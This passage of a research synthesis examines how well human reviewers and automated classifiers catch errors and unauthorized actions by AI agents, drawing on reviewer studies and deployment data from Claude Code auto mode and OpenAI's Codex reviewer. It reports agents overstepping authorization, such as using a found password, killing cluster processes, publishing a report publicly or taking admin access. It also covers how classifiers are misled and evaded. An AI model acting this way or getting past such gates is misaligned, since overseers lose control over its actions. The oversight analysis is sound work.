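Participants in the Python study couldn't reject a defective function, so they had to repair it. They recognized the defect in 32 cases, including two they found another way, and repaired it in 28. A reject button might therefore have stopped 45% of the silent defects instead of 39%. Similarly, the three people who noticed that the aquarium price was estimated could have rejected the answer, but none of them managed to correct it. The refund note is easier to correct because reviewers can find the right number in clause 4.

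*EduPanel* (2026) is one of two studies that come closer to an editing task. Experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They recorded how much they agreed with each rating, so the results don't show whether they would have corrected the errors they noticed.

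In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members accepted, edited or rejected each finding that an agent had drafted about the impact of scholars' research. This is close to how a company would review notes. But the study had no planted errors and no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors the reviewers missed or whether editing helped.

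### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

The studies so far treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, apart from what she learns during a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents reduces it. Their paper contains no new experiment and draws on earlier research about automation. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers design agents to work with little intervention. The user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans and results faster than she can read them.
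2. Repeated approval requests tire her, and she stops looking closely at what she approves.
3. Because she no longer does the underlying work, she loses the skill she needs to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.
4. If developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, a tired reviewer's quick approval counts in the agent's favor. Training may then favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review less likely still.

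The experiments support parts of this. The ordinary trace in Magentic-UI gave people plenty to read, but they still missed errors that changed the result. The new interface also shows how step 4 could begin. Users were faster and more confident with it but caught no more errors, so a developer who measured only speed and confidence would have called it an improvement.

There is less support for the claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Participants in the Python study did better in the second round, and those who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the others. But a slow loss of skill wouldn't show up in a single session, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how they used agents. Skilled programmers did better, so if years of delegation made people worse at Python, they would probably catch fewer defects. None of these experiments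 followed anyone long enough to find out whether this happens, and none tested whether training on approvals changes what agents produce.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They accept that tools can help, but reply that explanations rely on the same mental abilities that heavy AI use may weaken, and can increase misplaced trust. The results with Magentic-UI's new interface fit this reply. The approval-screen experiment favors the objection, since people with more evidence caught many more violations, at least in one 20-minute session.

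Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The improvement in the Python study is some evidence that people can adapt, but it came after participants had seen exactly where they had gone wrong.

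One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's, which would address the most common failure in the Python study. For the refund note, the screen would first show Alice the contract and ask her for the refund window, then reveal that the agent had written "60 days". This would make her compare the note with the contract instead of relying on a generic check. The method would take longer than reading one line, and none of these experiments tested it on agents' proposals.

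### How close the experiments come to a shared write

| Study | What people decided | Share of cases with a hidden error or violation | How it differs from a gate on shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether a function was ready to hand in | One third | They had to repair errors and couldn't reject the work |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Whether a finished answer was correct | Half | The run was over, and the answer had no further effect |
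| Hossain and colleagues | Whether an action could go ahead | Half | They judged actions against a user's instructions, not claims that others would rely on |
| Yan | Whether an action could go ahead | 7 of 18 | They judged whether an action was acceptable, not whether a fact was true |

In all four studies, reviewers faced a much higher error rate than the 5% assumed in the refund example. People who find a problem in every second or third case have a reason to keep looking, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare. The measured catch rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a real queue. But they may be too low in other ways, because a support manager who knows the contract would judge a refund note better than a volunteer who has never seen the material, and she has to deal with the consequences if the note is wrong.

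A company can measure the catch rate in its own queue by planting errors, a method that Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose the company adds two false notes to Alice's queue each working day. The software must discard them even if she approves them, so that they don't enter the knowledge base. If she catches 20 of the 40 notes planted over 20 working days, her catch rate is probably between 35% and 65%. That range is wide, but narrower than the spread between published studies.

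The planted notes have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because obviously false ones would inflate the catch rate. If the company shows Alice the planted notes she missed, she gets feedback like that given to participants between rounds of the Python study. Otherwise, she may never learn that she approved a wrong note. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to evaluate staff.

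## What approval records from deployed systems show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but the rate would be just as high if users checked carefully and nearly all the requests were sound.

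### Why an acceptance rate doesn't reveal the catch rate

Suppose two companies each have a person review 1,000 proposed notes, and 50 of the notes at each company are wrong.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Sound notes rejected | 25 | 65 |
| Notes accepted | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |
| Wrong notes among those accepted | 5 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

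The second reviewer clicks through most requests and rejects notes mainly because she dislikes the wording. At the earlier prices of $2 per review and $10 per sound note, the first gate pays for itself if a wrong note costs more than $50, and the second only if it costs more than $530. At the $196 per wrong note in the refund example, only the first gate is worth keeping.

An acceptance rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can have caught. At a 97% acceptance rate, a reviewer rejects 30 proposals in 1,000, so if 50 are wrong, she has caught at most 60% of them. But calculating this limit requires the error rate, which an approval log doesn't contain.

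The log also omits actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. A plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that in roughly 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds, not because they had caught an error.

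### How Claude Code's automatic approver works

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which software decides on most actions. New terminal and VS Code sessions now start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching, or anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Runs at once |
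| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs at once |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere | Goes to a classifier |

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one it has to judge. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. Including both the explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses but made the classifier block actions that users had clearly asked for.

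The model decides in two stages. It first outputs yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

This design catches dangerous commands better than wrong facts. If the refund agent saved its note through an outside tool, the classifier would receive the words "Refund window: 60 days" but not the contract, because the agent received that as a tool result. The classifier could check whether the user had asked for a note, but not whether the note was correct. If the knowledge base were a folder of files inside the project, the classifier would not check the note at all. Anthropic exempts such edits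 because people can review them later through version control, but that protects a shared file only if someone reviews the edit before other agents read it.

A team can still require a person's approval for particular actions. Anthropic applies explicit "ask" and "deny" rules before the classifier, so an "ask" rule on the tool that saves notes would still require approval before the agent saves a note.

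### What the classifier's error rates measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
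|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Matching an approval to the exact write is meant to prevent this error of applying permission for one action to another.

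The 17% figure can't be used to judge whether the classifier is better than a person, because a human miss rate can't be calculated from the 52 actions. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. People stopped every action in the first group by definition, and the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

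*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the user's permission extended. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped, largely because file edits never reached the classifier. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so the 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but the unchecked file edits are a serious concern for a team whose agents share files inside a project.

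#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may work freely. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it asked the user.

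The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved by hand. This measures convenience rather than safety, since a program that approved everything would score 100%. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

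### People and software judging the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval and auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

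| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to agree would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. Developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

People in the experiments described earlier did far better, catching between 45% and 76% of violations at an approval screen. But half the actions in those experiments were violations, while these testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of routine ones, which is closer to a real approval queue. The testers' refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

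For other reasons, 13.6% is probably too low for a reviewer at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to complete a study. Anthropic also has a product to promote. The result concerns commands that look dangerous, whereas a wrong note looks ordinary. Reviewers who miss an obviously destructive command may well miss a wrong note too, but the classifier's 89% wouldn't carry over to notes, because the classifier checks whether an action is permitted, not whether a note is true.

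### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

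The difference may come partly from which work people choose to approve manually. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production systems. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If other users do likewise, manual sessions include more of the work that can do serious harm. A session with manual approval may also contain commands that a standing rule let through, so the 6.3% isn't the share in which a person approved the harmful action.

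Vorwerck's article features satisfied customers chosen by the vendor. Still, they place their manual checks roughly where a commit takes effect, at changes to live systems and messages to other people. For example, Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

#### Writes that a gate stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using it. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs during training jobs. In the second case, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier caught all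 three, so these cases support having a check before the write, but they are not evidence that a person should do the checking.

#### Writes that did harm after approval

First-hand accounts of someone approving a specific write that then caused damage are hard to find. Anthropic describes some harmful incidents from its internal log, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, but doesn't say whether anyone had approved the deletion.

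*Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes two test cases in which auto mode was the approver and a command had destructive side effects. In one, the user asked Claude to deploy a project by running a tool, and the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command meant to update a database also dropped three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, so a person reading them would have had little reason to refuse.

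The researchers' own approver stopped both. It received a report of what the command had changed in a sandbox. The report was typically less than a kilobyte long, compared with more than 60 kilobytes for the raw record. An approval screen for the refund note could similarly list every entry that the write would add, change or delete.

### Corrections and interruptions during the work

Developers who accept nearly every permission prompt object to the results far more often than they refuse prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

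These figures are compatible with a 93% or 97% acceptance rate because a permission prompt shows users a command before it runs, while pushback comes when they can see what the agent produced. Reviewing the result afterwards is often good enough in programming, because a developer can still leave bad code out of the commit. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote in SWE-chat ended up in commits, and developers had discarded most of the rest. A shared note, however, becomes available to other conversations without this second review.

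Pushback also doesn't measure the share of errors that users caught, because it includes users who changed their minds and nobody counted the errors that users missed. A language model assigned the labels, and in a check on 100 prompts it agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65% of what it produced. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better or the developers may have looked less closely. Security scans found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. This gives some support to the second explanation, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

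SWE-chat also supports the idea that people pay attention to plans. Claude Code makes a particular tool call when it has finished planning and is ready to start work. That call accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

#### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

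Anthropic believes experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That may be right, but the interruptions don't show that these users catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who don't approve steps in advance also have more chances to interrupt.

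Reviewers can intervene less often because the agent has improved. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, more capable coding agents needed fewer corrections. If a company's reviewers reject fewer of an agent's notes each month, the company can't tell from that trend alone whether the notes have improved or the reviewers have stopped reading them.

### How one company could measure its own gate

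A company can test whether its approval checkpoint works by planting errors, blindly rechecking real decisions and recording review times. Together, these provide data that an approval log lacks.

Planting two false notes a day, as suggested earlier, gives the company 100 in ten weeks, enough to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The company should also run any automatic check it is considering on the same notes, without letting it block anything. It can then compare the software and the reviewer on identical cases, in a table like Anthropic's. For refund notes, the automatic check would need access to the contract.

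Planted notes may not resemble the errors that actually get through, so a second person should check real notes blind, seeing each note and its source but not the reviewer's decision. At the two invented companies, this person could check all 70 rejected notes and a random 200 of the 930 accepted ones, in mixed order.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes among the 70 rejected | 45 | 5 |
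| Wrong notes expected in the sample of 200 accepted | About 1 | About 10 |
| Estimated wrong notes among all 930 accepted | About 5 | About 45 |
| Estimated catch rate | About 90% | About 10% |

At three minutes each, the 270 checks would take 13.5 hours and cost $540 at $40 an hour. They would distinguish between two gates with identical acceptance rates. Planting some errors in the checker's pile too would show how many she misses herself.

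The checker needs an "unsure" option. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether users had authorized each of 106 writes, without knowing the official answers. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the writes got no clear majority for yes or no.

The software should record how long each review takes and whether the reviewer opened the source. If the second company's reviewer spends ten seconds on each note instead of three minutes, a review costs 11 cents instead of $2, and her gate breaks even when each wrong note costs about $152 instead of $530. Wrong notes cost $196 each, so her gate would save about 22 cents per proposal even though it stops only one error in ten. The first reviewer takes 18 times as long and saves $6.57 per proposal.
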